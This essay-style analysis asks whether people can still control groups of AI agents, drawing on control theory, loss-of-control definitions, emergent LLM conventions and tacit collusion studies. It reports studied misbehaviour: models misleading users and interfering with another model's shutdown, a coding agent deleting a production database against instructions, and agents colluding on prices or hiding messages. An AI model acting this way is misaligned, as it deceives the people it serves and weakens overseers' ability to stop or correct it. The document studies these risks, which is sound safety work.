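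An imagined case shows how far the definitions differ. A thousand cafés each use an AI agent to buy coffee beans at an online auction. Each owner sets a budget and a list of acceptable beans but doesn't tell the agent how to treat the other agents. Within a month, the agents settle on a convention that nobody ordered, in which no agent bids on a sack that another has already bid on. Each café saves about $20 a day, which comes out of the growers' earnings. Any owner can still switch off their agent, and the company that runs the auction can close it.

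### One person and one machine

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a self-driving car. Under explicit control, a car told to stop does so at once, even on the highway. Under implicit control, it applies some common sense and stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger is looking for a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a request and stops at a gym because it has decided that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

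The car makes more of the decisions at each step. Yampolskiy doubts that any of the four steps gives people both control and safety, because they can give harmful or contradictory orders if they keep control and depend on the machine's judgement if they give it up. His argument is about superintelligent AI that improves itself, so it doesn't show that café owners will lose control of their purchasing agents.

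All thousand café agents could be under aligned control. Each has worked out that its owner wants good beans at a low price, and that leaving the other agents' sacks alone is a way to get them. Yet no owner chose this convention. The four kinds of control can't describe this, because each concerns how one machine treats one person's wishes. Yampolskiy deliberately left groups out because he expects several AI systems to be harder to make safe than one. If nobody can make one safe, he sees no need to analyse the harder case. Anyone who thinks people can control one agent still has to explain how they would control a large group.

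*Impossibility Results in AI*, a 2021 survey, gives a broader definition that covers groups. Under this definition, A controls B if A can influence B to bring about the states of the world that A wants. B can be any part of the world, including all thousand agents together. No single owner controls the group in this sense, because one café's instructions don't change what the other agents do. The auction company might control it if it could change the rules so that the agents competed again. According to the survey, such control is not enough for safety, since people often make unsafe choices themselves.

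Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) instead define loss of control from the developer's point of view in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They build on Yampolskiy's middle two kinds of control, implicit and aligned, and say that control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. The café agents' convention would surprise their developer, so it might count as a failure to predict, but it would not count as a failure to steer if the developer could retrain the agents to bid normally.

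This choice of definition affects what the evidence seems to show. Uuk and colleagues consider only AI systems that seek power and resist correction, and they judge this kind of loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025, looking for eight properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. A single system could have any of these properties, so the review provides little evidence about whether harmless-looking agents could form a group that nobody can steer.

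### How bad and how lasting the loss must be

Many official definitions require serious or lasting harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The cafés are far from meeting this definition, because any owner can switch off an agent and lose only the savings it brings. The definition also excludes agents controlled by the wrong person. If a thief stole the agents and directed them, they would still be under someone's control, though not their owners'.

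The report focuses on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. It mentions passive loss, or handover, only in a footnote, and discusses related risks to human autonomy in another chapter. Passive loss is the more likely danger for the cafés. After a few years of automatic buying, the owners might no longer know any growers or be able to judge a sack of beans. In a clinical study the report cites, doctors' ability to find tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after they began using it.

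Small differences in wording can change which cases count as loss of control. The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", which left open whether a very costly recovery would count as a path. The 2026 edition includes cases where recovery is possible but very costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older wording but explicitly covers active and passive loss of control, whether one AI system is involved or many. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a guide to emergency planning, treats costly and impossible recovery as separate categories. Recovery could be impossible without extinction, but people would be stuck with the outcome indefinitely.

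None of these definitions specifies for whom the cost must be extreme. If going back to human buyers cost each café a year's profit, many owners would be ruined, but a government could pay the whole bill without much trouble. A convention could therefore be well within the state's control even if the people who live with it can't control it.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, define three degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. They grade events by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the AI system and the harm it has set in motion). A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human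 extinction.

Stix and colleagues separate deviation from bounded loss using a threshold of about $1.4 billion in today's money, which the US government used to identify national-level emergencies. The growers lose $20 a day to each of a thousand cafés, for a total of $7.3 million a year. At that rate, their losses would take about 190 years to reach the threshold, so the convention is a deviation.

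This result exposes a weakness in the method. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works but found only 12 passages that described a loss of control in enough detail to estimate its economic cost. They used that one estimate for both severity and persistence. Their graph therefore cannot show that an event has a low economic cost but is almost impossible to undo. A convention among agents could easily fit this description, since it might do little damage on any given day and still be very hard to remove.

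A graded scale can also draw attention away from slow changes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets the top level at the point where corrective measures no longer work and harm occurs at scale. The institute also expects loss of control to emerge gradually. If it is right, people who wait for the top level will recognise the problem only after their remedies have stopped working.

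### What laws and codes cover

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, sets a lower threshold for loss of control. It describes the risk as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that this wording could cover a model that cheats on a test, or a real case in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything. The International AI Safety Report's definition would exclude both, since people regained control easily.

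The Code refers to "a model", which makes it hard to apply to the cafés. Their agents might run on five different models from five companies. Each company could direct, modify and shut down its own model, so none would have lost control in the Code's sense, even though none could end the convention alone. If all the agents ran on one model, its developer could stop them by shutting it down, but this would also cut off everyone else who used it. If that were too disruptive to do, the developer would have less control than the Code's definition suggests.

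California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Loss of control of such a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the cafés' convention could drive every grower out of business without being covered. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader. Its long list of behaviours includes operating "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". An unrequested agreement among purchasing agents could meet that description before it had harmed anyone.

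*The Missing Boundary* (2026) gives the test that comes closest to settling cases from records alone. An agent's run shows loss of control if the agent takes an action its operator has not authorised, the action changes something observable outside the agent, and no safeguard interrupts the change. An agent that only considers an unauthorised action, or tries one and fails, has not caused loss of control. Investigators can apply this test without guessing what the agent intended.

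Checking each agent's actions against its permissions works well for break-ins and deleted databases, but it can miss a change in how a whole group behaves. In the café example, every purchase is within budget and on the list, so the owners have authorised everything the agents buy. The convention consists mainly of bids that the agents don't make, which leaves few actions to check. The test finds a violation only if the agents needed an unauthorised action to reach their agreement, such as sending messages to one another, and most owners would never have thought about whether to allow that.

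### Control as reaching one's goals

Chin and colleagues see control mainly as setting and reaching goals. They add that the goals must be plausibly attainable and that people must reach them reliably. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and successes that depend on luck, such as winning the lottery. A person, a company or even a loose community of researchers can set the goal, and may rely on machines, other people or both to reach it. An AI system can also be in control in this sense if it behaves as though it has goals, whether or not it is conscious.

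Control of this kind has four conditions. The first is that people can set goals and change them. Suppose one café owner decides to pay growers more and tells her agent to bid even when another agent has bid first. If her agent keeps holding back because the other agents expect it to, this condition is not met, even though her original instructions are still working perfectly.

The second condition is a working control loop, which repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. A thermostat does this when it measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and turns on the heating. An owner who checks only the monthly coffee bill sees that the price has fallen but not why. She may decide that the agent has become a better buyer and not intervene.

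The third condition comes from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. In his simplest case, any given response produces a different outcome for each disturbance. A controller that faces 12 disturbances with only three responses therefore cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. To guarantee a single outcome, it needs 12 responses.

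Chin and colleagues extend the idea to strength, speed and frequency. A heater may be too weak for a blizzard, and a thermostat that checked the temperature once a year would be useless even with a powerful heater. They also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in practice, because a strong heater gives no protection if someone has set it never to run at full power. Their business example is Klarna, a payments company, which reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The assistant settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes for people. But service in unusual cases got much worse, and the company committed to hiring people again.

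The fourth condition is that the goals of the parts are sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company whose drivers choose how to drive and unload. The drivers' goals need to align with the company's only where they affect deliveries. The company needs drivers to want to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter whether they also want to learn the guitar after work.

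By this account, the café owners control their goal of buying cheap coffee. Growers who want a fair price have lost control of that goal, although no agent has taken anything from them or disobeyed anyone. An owner who also wants the growers to stay in business may be losing control of that goal because of the convention that saves her money. Definitions based only on whether people can stop an agent give the same answer for all these people, which is a strong reason to prefer Chin and colleagues' approach.

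The breadth of Chin and colleagues' definition is also a weakness. They accept that someone who misses a train has lost some control, and that such losses happen all the time. They argue that the important thing is whether people can recover from a failure before it spreads. That seems right, but their definition must then be combined with something like severity and persistence to distinguish an everyday setback from a disaster.

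Some theorists reject the idea of controlling a society. Watson and Brezovec (2025), who build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, argue that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it, because the system responds by its own logic. They recommend studying that logic and shaping the conditions in which the system operates. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping conditions is itself close to a form of control. For example, a delivery company can get parcels delivered without steering the trucks by promising punctual drivers a bonus. If shaping conditions reliably produces the result people want, the remaining disagreement seems to be mostly about whether to call it control.

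A harder problem for their framework is that agents, unlike a room with a thermostat, can react to attempts to control them. The thousand café agents form 499,500 possible pairs, too many for an auction company to watch for signs of an agreement. The company could instead keep each bid secret until the sale closed. No agent would then know which sacks to leave alone, so one new rule would deal with all the pairs. This differs from Ashby's simplest case because a single response covers many disturbances. But the agents might start telling one another about their bids in private messages, and the company would then need another response. Chin and colleagues leave these strategic situations, in which others adjust to what the controller does, to further work. The omission is serious for agent societies, where such reactions may be common.

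### How much people can read

Scale can overwhelm sensing before any other part of the control loop. The July message board carried over 70,000 messages and files in about 124 hours. Reading everything as it appeared, at one item a minute, would have taken more than nine people working without a break, or more than 28 working eight-hour shifts. A minute is very little time to read a file of computer code, and these readers would have had no time to discuss or act on what they found.

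People could read a random sample of messages, which works well for common behaviour but badly for rare behaviour. If one message in five concerned a break-in, a sample of 20 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one. If only one message in a thousand did, the chance would be about 2%. A reader would need nearly 3,000 messages to raise it to 95%, which would take 50 hours at one a minute, and the break-in might have succeeded by then.

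Reading everything might not reveal the cafés' convention either. If the agents reached it by watching one another's bids, there would be no message to find. An analyst could discover it by comparing prices before and after it began, or by noticing that rival agents never bid on the same sack. Chin and colleagues argue that the goal should determine what to measure. Someone responsible for fair prices needs market data, and a complete record of each agent's reasoning might not help them.

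Having people approve each step does not guarantee that they notice problems. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the International AI Safety Report, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Human approval failed more seriously at Starbucks Korea in May 2026, when the company advertised a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people thought mocked South Korea's democracy movement. Chin and colleagues report that, according to the company's investigation, staff had asked an AI tool for the slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

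### Power that people hold in reserve

People don't have to approve every action agents take if they can step in when something goes wrong. This idea, called reserve control, draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time even if he never does. Pettit objects to one person's power over another for this reason, but the example also shows that control can exist while nobody is using it. Many people would like to have this kind of control over agents.

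A café owner has reserve control over her own agent if she could notice a problem, the agent would obey a new instruction, and the instruction would arrive before the damage was done. An off switch alone doesn't meet all these conditions, because an owner who never learns of the convention has no reason to use it. If she does learn of it and switches off her agent, her own purchases stop but the other 999 agents continue as before, so she has reserve control over her agent but not over the convention.

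Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), a contribution to the debate over autonomous weapons. Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones, and to the relevant facts of its situation. Their tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for what it does. Neither condition requires a person to operate the system constantly.

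Each café agent may meet both conditions, because it responds to its owner's wish for cheap beans, and the owner knows what it does and accepts responsibility for its purchases. The convention that emerges from the group may not. It would pass the tracking test only if it changed when the owners came to believe that the growers deserved more and instructed their agents accordingly. The tracing test is even harder to pass. The owners understand their agents, the developers understand the software and the auction company understands the bidding rules, but perhaps nobody understands the convention or feels responsible for it. A thousand agents can therefore each be under meaningful human control while the result of their interaction is not.

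This standard is stricter than reserve control in one way and looser in another. An owner with a reliable off switch might still fail it if her agent ignored everything she cared about until she pressed the switch, while a weapon that responded properly to its commander's reasons might pass even if nobody could recall it after launch. It seems wise to require both kinds of control for agent societies, because agents that respond well to human reasons may still make mistakes, and a power to intervene is of little use if people need it constantly.

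### When autonomy and control can coexist

The political scientist Robert Dahl considered a similar problem in *Dilemmas of Pluralist Democracy* (1982). Democracies need organisations that governments don't run, such as trade unions, churches and businesses, but these organisations can use their independence to harm others. Dahl called an organisation relatively autonomous if it does things that others consider harmful and that nobody can prevent, or can prevent only by losing more than they would gain. An organisation can therefore be more or less autonomous, and its autonomy can vary by subject, as when a union chooses its leaders freely but has to obey safety laws.

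Autonomy and control can therefore coexist when they apply to different matters or at different levels. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who, with a dog, can move a flock without directing any one sheep. Similarly, a café owner who sets the budget and lets her agent choose among sellers gives it only delegated autonomy.

An owner may need to give up control at one level to keep it at another. If each lot sold in ten seconds, an owner who insisted on approving every bid would lose most auctions and run out of coffee. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more freedom lets an agent handle more situations but also gives it more ways to depart from what its owner wants, while tighter rules limit those departures but make the agent less capable. No balance is best for every task, so the owner has to keep adjusting it as the agent and the market change.

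Agents' autonomy conflicts with human control when the agents can change the conditions that control depends on. An agent that can raise its own budget is no longer bound by the limit its owner set. An agent that can hide its messages makes it harder for its owner to observe what it is doing. A fast market also weakens control, even if the agents hide nothing, because an owner who needs a minute to object can't stop a purchase that takes a second. She can still control an agent in such a market through rules she sets beforehand, but only in the situations she foresees.

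Agents can also become hard to control because stopping them becomes too expensive, even if they don't change their limits or hide anything. The café owners face the same dilemma as the fishing captains. An owner who orders her agent to break the convention gives up some of her $20 a day and barely changes what the growers earn. The convention could therefore continue for years even if most owners disliked it, and it would begin to look autonomous in Dahl's sense, though no agent had ever refused an instruction. The owners could end it together if they found a way to agree and to check that everyone kept to the agreement.

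The claim that people control the cafés' agents is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who controls what, and at what level.

| Who | Over what | At what level | In control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One café owner | What her agent buys | One café | Yes |
| One café owner | Whether the agents compete | The whole group | No |
| All the owners together | Whether the agents compete | The whole group | Only if they can coordinate |
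| The auction company | The bidding rules | The market | Yes, unless the agents find a way around them |
| The growers | The price of their beans | The market | Much less than before |

The same three questions explain part of the disagreement about whether people still control real agent societies. Those who think control has already been lost tend to cite what agents did without permission, while those who disagree tend to cite who could switch the agents off.

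## Whether groups of agents acquire goals and norms that nobody chose

The café owners' agents stopped bidding against one another, though the owners never asked them to. We could say that the group had the goal of getting cheap coffee, or that each agent had that goal for its own café and the convention grew out of a thousand separate efforts. Correcting agents one at a time may not change a goal that belongs to the group, but if only the agents have goals, changing the goals of enough agents will change what the group does.

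Groups acquire norms more easily than goals because a goal requires something that can pursue it. A norm such as driving on the right requires only that members follow it because they expect the others to.

### What it takes for a group to have a goal

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List sets three conditions for any agent. It must have states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals. It must also be able to act on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three.

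List thinks that companies, courts and states can also meet the conditions for agency, because social scientists cannot explain what these groups do without treating them as agents. For example, economists explain a firm's prices by its pursuit of profit, even when its managers disagree about strategy. Treating the pedestrians on a street as a single agent would not help explain what they do.

Acting together is not enough to make a group an agent in its own right. When workers strike, List regards the individual workers as the agents, even if they share an intention. By this standard, the agents on the July message board resemble striking workers more than a company, because each agent's goal of passing its own test explains most of what the group did.

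Treating a group as an agent matters most when its conclusions differ from those of its members. *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* summarises an example Pettit used, in which three judges decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant broke it only if the contract forbade a certain act (P) and he committed that act (Q).

| | P: the contract forbade it | Q: he did it | P and Q: he broke the contract |
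|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but a majority accepts P, a majority accepts Q, and a majority rejects "P and Q". If the court votes only on the last column, the defendant wins, but the verdict contradicts the court's own views on P and Q. If it votes on P and Q separately and derives the verdict from the results, he loses, although two of the three judges think he should win.

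The reverse mismatch is also possible. In an example from *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, three judges decide whether to order a retrial, which either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession would justify. One judge finds only that evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it.

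List and Pettit proved that no voting rule solves the problem completely. If a rule works for any consistent set of individual views, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question in the same way from the members' answers to it, it will sometimes give the group contradictory or incomplete views. To stay consistent, a group must relax one of these requirements, for example by letting its votes on the premises settle the conclusion.

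A group that votes on three premises can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose three agents manage a shop's money and will buy a van only if the shop needs one, the van is reliable and the shop can afford it. Each agent doubts a different premise and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the purchase. If they vote on each premise separately and follow the results, every premise passes two to one and they buy the van.

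In this way, a group can adopt an aim that nobody chose, even if no agent misbehaves. But this requires a procedure that combines many judgements into one, and members who accept the result. The vetoes on the July board only let one agent block a proposal, which falls far short of such a procedure. Members can also manipulate a procedure. For example, a judge who wants the defendant to win could deny a premise that she privately accepts. Some philosophers argue on these grounds that treating the group as an agent hides what its members are doing.

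### Four origins of an apparent goal

Observers usually infer a group's goal from what its agents do or write, but the same behaviour can have different causes. Suppose a hundred agents schedule deliveries for a hundred shops, and all begin to hoard computing credit. They might do so because they were instructed to, because they are imitating human text, because hoarding helps with an assigned task, or because they influenced one another.

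| Origin | How the hoarding might begin | What to change | What should happen if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A shared setup file tells agents to keep a reserve | Delete the line and start fresh copies | Hoarding stops |
| Imitation | The model has absorbed people's advice about saving | Give one agent the same choice in words that don't suggest money | Hoarding weakens |
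| Means to a task | A reserve helps agents to finish late deliveries | Guarantee enough credit for every delivery | Hoarding stops |
| Interaction | Agents see others' reserves and try to match them | Run the agents apart, then together | Hoarding appears only when they are together |

The fresh copies are necessary because agents that have hoarded for a month may have written the habit into their memories, where it would remain after the instruction is gone. An agent's written reasoning can suggest which cause to test first, but it is weaker evidence than the effect of changing the conditions, since an agent may give a reason that did not drive its choice.

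Real cases often mix these causes. Moltbook's religion, for example, could have got its style from human text and spread through interaction. But only interaction makes a goal the product of the group. A thousand agents can share a goal that nobody chose without ever interacting, if they are copies of a model that absorbed the same tendency from human writing.

### How agents agreed on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the best-known controlled test of interaction. In most of their experiments, 24 instances of one language model played a naming game. In each turn, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five turns. Its instructions were to maximise its own points and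 did not mention that it belonged to a larger group.

At first, partners rarely chose the same letter. Then one letter became more common until the whole group used it. This happened by about the 15th round for three of the four models and later for Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that chose from 26 letters.

The researchers gave every agent a reason to want some convention by rewarding matches, but nobody chose the winning letter, which emerged from the agents' interactions. The experiment shows how a group can settle on a norm but does not show it acquiring a new goal.

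Some letters won far more often than they would have if each had an equal chance. This was partly because agents preferred A from the start when the list included the whole alphabet, and the groups settled on A. But some letters won more often even when individual agents showed no initial preference.

Ashery and colleagues traced this effect in a game with only two letters, Q and M. With no history to go on, agents running on Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, which over 10,000 trials is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third turn, they picked it 56.3% of the time. Agents that had just matched nearly always kept their letter, and agents that had just failed to match nearly always switched. After two failures, though, they favored M. Agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while agents that had played Q and then M went back to Q only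 45% of the time. This gave M a small lead, which meant agents that played M found more partners to match, and the lead grew until M had taken over.

The researchers rightly conclude that developers must test groups as well as single agents for bias, but their claim that the bias emerges without any individual bias is too strong. A single agent favours M once it has two particular memories. A developer could discover this by giving one agent invented histories, without running a group.

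It is hard to know which histories to invent. With two letters, each turn has four possible outcomes, so an agent's last five turns can take 1,024 forms. With ten letters, they can take 10 billion. Running the group is a practical way to find out which histories agents encounter.

### What agents pick up from one another

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents on an empty 50-by-50 grid. All ten used the same small version of Llama 2, started with no personality or memories, and differed at first only in name and position. At each of 100 steps, every agent wrote a message that others within five squares could read, updated a summary of its situation, and moved or stayed put.

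The agents began to mention hills, caves, trees and treasure that did not exist, and these inventions spread among nearby agents. One agent used hashtags such as "#cooperation" in the first step. A neighbour copied them, and another agent adopted them after it joined the cluster. On a personality questionnaire, nine of the ten agents had the same personality type before the simulation, and the ten had five types between them afterwards.

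The hashtags are better evidence of a shared habit than the questionnaire is of individuality. The agents' first answers were close to the midpoint on three of the four scales, so a few different answers could change an agent's type. The model's output is also partly random, so even agents that never met would build up different memories. The habit of using hashtags, though, must have come from human text, even if these particular ones spread by interaction. Lee and colleagues add that behaving differently is a weaker kind of individuality than having objectives of one's own.

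In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulated world ten times, for about 700 hours in all, to see whether patterns from one run would appear again. Each run had 50 agents with written characters and memories that they maintained themselves. The agents could post publicly, send private messages, join group workspaces or do nothing, and nobody gave them a task.

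In all ten worlds, agents contacted many others at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs (those in contact for at least seven hours in a row). Some pairs formed in several worlds, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain. Similarity between agents' written characters did little to predict which pairs would last. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours of contact were 1.24 times as likely as average to last.

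Nobody chose these pairs, but an operator who had run the world several times beforehand could have predicted some of them. This is useful for control because people can anticipate a pattern even when it isn't visible in any single agent.

The researchers also swapped written characters and memories between agents. When an agent received another agent's character, its behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the other agent's. When it received the other agent's memories instead, its behaviour moved slightly further. In Alisch and colleagues' worlds, then, an agent's written record of its experiences mattered at least as much as the character it started with. This bears on the dispute about Moltbook, where one study concluded that an agent's development depends mainly on its model and initial instructions.

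The exchange does not cleanly separate instruction from interaction, though. If the two influences were independent, receiving both would move an agent 120% of the way, past the agent it was copying. They probably overlap because agents write memories that fit their characters, so an agent that receives another's memories also receives some of its character.

The choice of model also matters. Lasting pairs recurred more often than sociability would explain, but only with the main model and set of characters. The effect of first contact did not appear in ten worlds that ran on Llama 4 Scout.

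### Higher prices without an agreement

Simulated markets show most clearly how a harmful norm can arise from an assigned goal. Sellers sometimes keep prices high without agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two agents sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Its price in dollars is 12 minus their combined supply in thousands of units.

| | Units supplied by each | Price | Profit of each |
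|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $4.00 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 |
| Only the first holds back | 3,000 and 4,500 | $4.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

Both sellers earn more when both hold back, but either could earn even more for a day by competing harder. If they meet repeatedly, each can learn that doing so lowers its profits the next day. With two such products, the sellers can also avoid competition by each selling a different one. Each then earns $36,000, instead of the $32,000 it would earn if they competed in both.

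*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language-model agents divided up simulated markets with several products. It also cites earlier work in which such agents colluded on price without being instructed to and without any direct way to communicate.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews a series of experiments in which learning programs simpler than language models also arrived at prices above the competitive level. These programs were trained on no text and had only their own past profits to learn from. A language model that colludes may be imitating economics textbooks, but human text is not necessary for the result. The best explanation is that limiting competition serves the goal of profit that people assigned, so changing that goal should change the behaviour.

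This line of research also has the best evidence from outside the laboratory. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes a study of German petrol stations in places with only two competitors. Profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This is consistent with the effect coming from interaction between the programs. However, the software did not run on language models, and the station owners had decided to use it.

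Most of this research is about markets with two sellers. In theory, collusion becomes harder as the number of sellers grows, and experiments with people confirm this. A convention among a thousand café agents would therefore be much more surprising than collusion between two.

### Models that protect other models

Agents may also bring goals that nobody assigned them into a group. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes tests of eight leading models in which another model faced shutdown. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with the other one but never asked it to protect it. All eight showed some protective behaviour, such as misleading the user or interfering with the shutdown, even though this went against the user's instructions. They did so more often for models that had cooperated with them, but they also protected some that had not.

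No instruction explains this behaviour, and it was not a means to the assigned task, because it overrode that task. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that models may be imitating the way people protect others. They also mention a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". Unlike solidarity with other AIs, a general aversion to harm predicts that a model would also break rules to save a human colleague from dismissal.

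The tests involved single models that learned about another model, not communities whose members influenced one another. If the behaviour is a stable tendency, though, every instance of the model would have it. A society of such instances would appear to have adopted mutual protection as a common goal, even though each member had that goal before joining. In the July incident, agents persuaded others to join experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, which suggests that this tendency does not always prevail.

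### Whether safe behaviour fades in closed groups

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of agents cannot keep improving itself, remain cut off from people and stay safe at the same time.

The argument starts with a group that retrains itself only on text its own members produced. Some kinds of safe behaviour are rare, such as refusing an unusual type of dangerous request. If one output in a thousand shows such a behaviour and the group trains on a thousand outputs, there is a 37% chance that none will show it. Without examples to preserve it, the behaviour tends to become rarer and is even more likely to be missing from the next round.

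The mathematics behind this is sound but proves less than Wang and colleagues claim. It relies on the data processing inequality, which implies that a copy of a copy cannot contain more information about the original than the first copy did. A closed group therefore cannot end up with more information about human standards than it started with. But the theorem allows the amount to stay the same, as it would if the group stopped changing. To show a decline, Wang and colleagues have to assume that behaviour missing from the training data becomes rarer. They call the decline inevitable in their abstract, but only typical in their formal conclusion.

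They also tested two small systems built on Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In one system, a questioner and a solver repeatedly trained each other. In the other, agents talked and stored summaries of what they had learned. After each of 20 rounds, the researchers used an automated attack to try to get harmful answers to 50 dangerous requests. In the first system, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. In the second, resistance to attack fell more slowly but truthfulness fell faster.

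The score of 3.6 shows that the model already gave quite harmful answers under attack, so it had little safety to lose. It is also unclear how much of the decline is a social effect, since a questioner and a solver are barely a society. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes the same two problems in agents that modify themselves: self-training makes them refuse fewer unsafe requests, and stored experience can override their original limits. A single agent trained on its own output would be the right comparison for measuring what the group adds.

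Moltbook is not a closed society, though Wang and colleagues present it as a real example of one. People prompt many of its agents, and posting on the site does not retrain the models they run on. The study does support warning developers against letting agents learn from one another for long periods without outside data or checks.

### From small experiments to deployed agents

These experiments can show that an effect is possible, and sometimes how it happens. They are much less useful for estimating how often it will happen among deployed agents, because the results vary so much between models. Several of the models are also old, such as Llama 2 from 2023, and newer models may detect that they are in an experiment or infer its purpose.

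The way researchers script an experiment can produce its result. Earlier studies gave agents a list of possible partners, and the agents strongly preferred partners similar to themselves. When Alisch and colleagues let agents find their own partners, the agents showed no preference for others from the same region and only a weak one for similar personalities. From the earlier studies alone, one would have expected deployed agents to split into like-minded groups, but part of that pattern apparently came from the way the researchers asked.

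Some of the artificial features are more realistic than they look. The naming game used instances of one model, and most of the agents on the July board were also instances of one model. Their mailboxes and signed messages spread by imitation, much as the hashtags did. Laboratory and field evidence on norms therefore agree reasonably well, and the petrol stations add a case in which a norm apparently cost people money.

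There is much less evidence that groups acquire goals. In the naming game and the markets, people assigned the goal, and interaction shaped only how agents pursued it. The models that protected others had a goal that nobody assigned, but they did not get it from a group. No experiment described here shows a group that meets List's conditions and pursues an aim that none of its members has, although the van example shows that this is logically possible.

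A more informative experiment would give agents an instruction that conflicts with a norm. In the naming game, an agent lost nothing by using M instead of Q. Researchers could let a group settle on M, then tell some agents that their principals now want Q, and see whether those agents obey even when they lose points by doing so. If they kept using M, the norm would have begun to limit what their principals could do.

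### How many agents it takes to change a convention

Ashery and colleagues tested whether a few stubborn agents could overturn a convention. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter, then added agents that always played the other. Once there were enough of these agents, they converted the rest. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group. Among the models, it ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with.

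The two extremes are not strictly comparable because the model with the 2% result played in a larger group and remembered three turns instead of five, which probably made the old convention easier to forget. For the other models, the researchers counted only changes that happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

If the same range applied to the thousand café agents, between 20 and 670 agents that always bid a different way could change how all of them bid. An attacker could supply these agents, or the auction company might add agents that always bid competitively to restore competition. The café convention would probably be harder to change than a convention about which letter to use, because it saves each owner money, while the choice of letter has no value in itself.

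People who want to establish a good convention also have to consider which conventions a model tends to adopt. Llama 3.1 favored one letter so strongly that groups starting with the other abandoned it, even without a committed minority pushing for the change. A convention that people impose on agents could disappear in the same way, even if nobody attacks it.

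## Whether people could still stop or redirect an agent society

Adding stubborn agents to a group, as Ashery and colleagues did, is an indirect way to change its behavior. People would usually rather give the agents new instructions or switch them off. To do either, someone has to notice the problem in time, have the authority to act and have a method that works, and people have to be able to cope with the consequences. Which of these conditions is hardest to meet depends on who runs the agents.

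Suppose 10,000 AI agents book appointments at a city's clinics. Good slots go quickly, so the agents start holding three at a time and cancelling two the evening before. The clinics can't refill most of the cancelled slots in time, so patients wait months while doctors sit idle. No agent has disobeyed its principal. Someone would have to impose a limit of one booking per patient, which would solve the problem without shutting down any agents.

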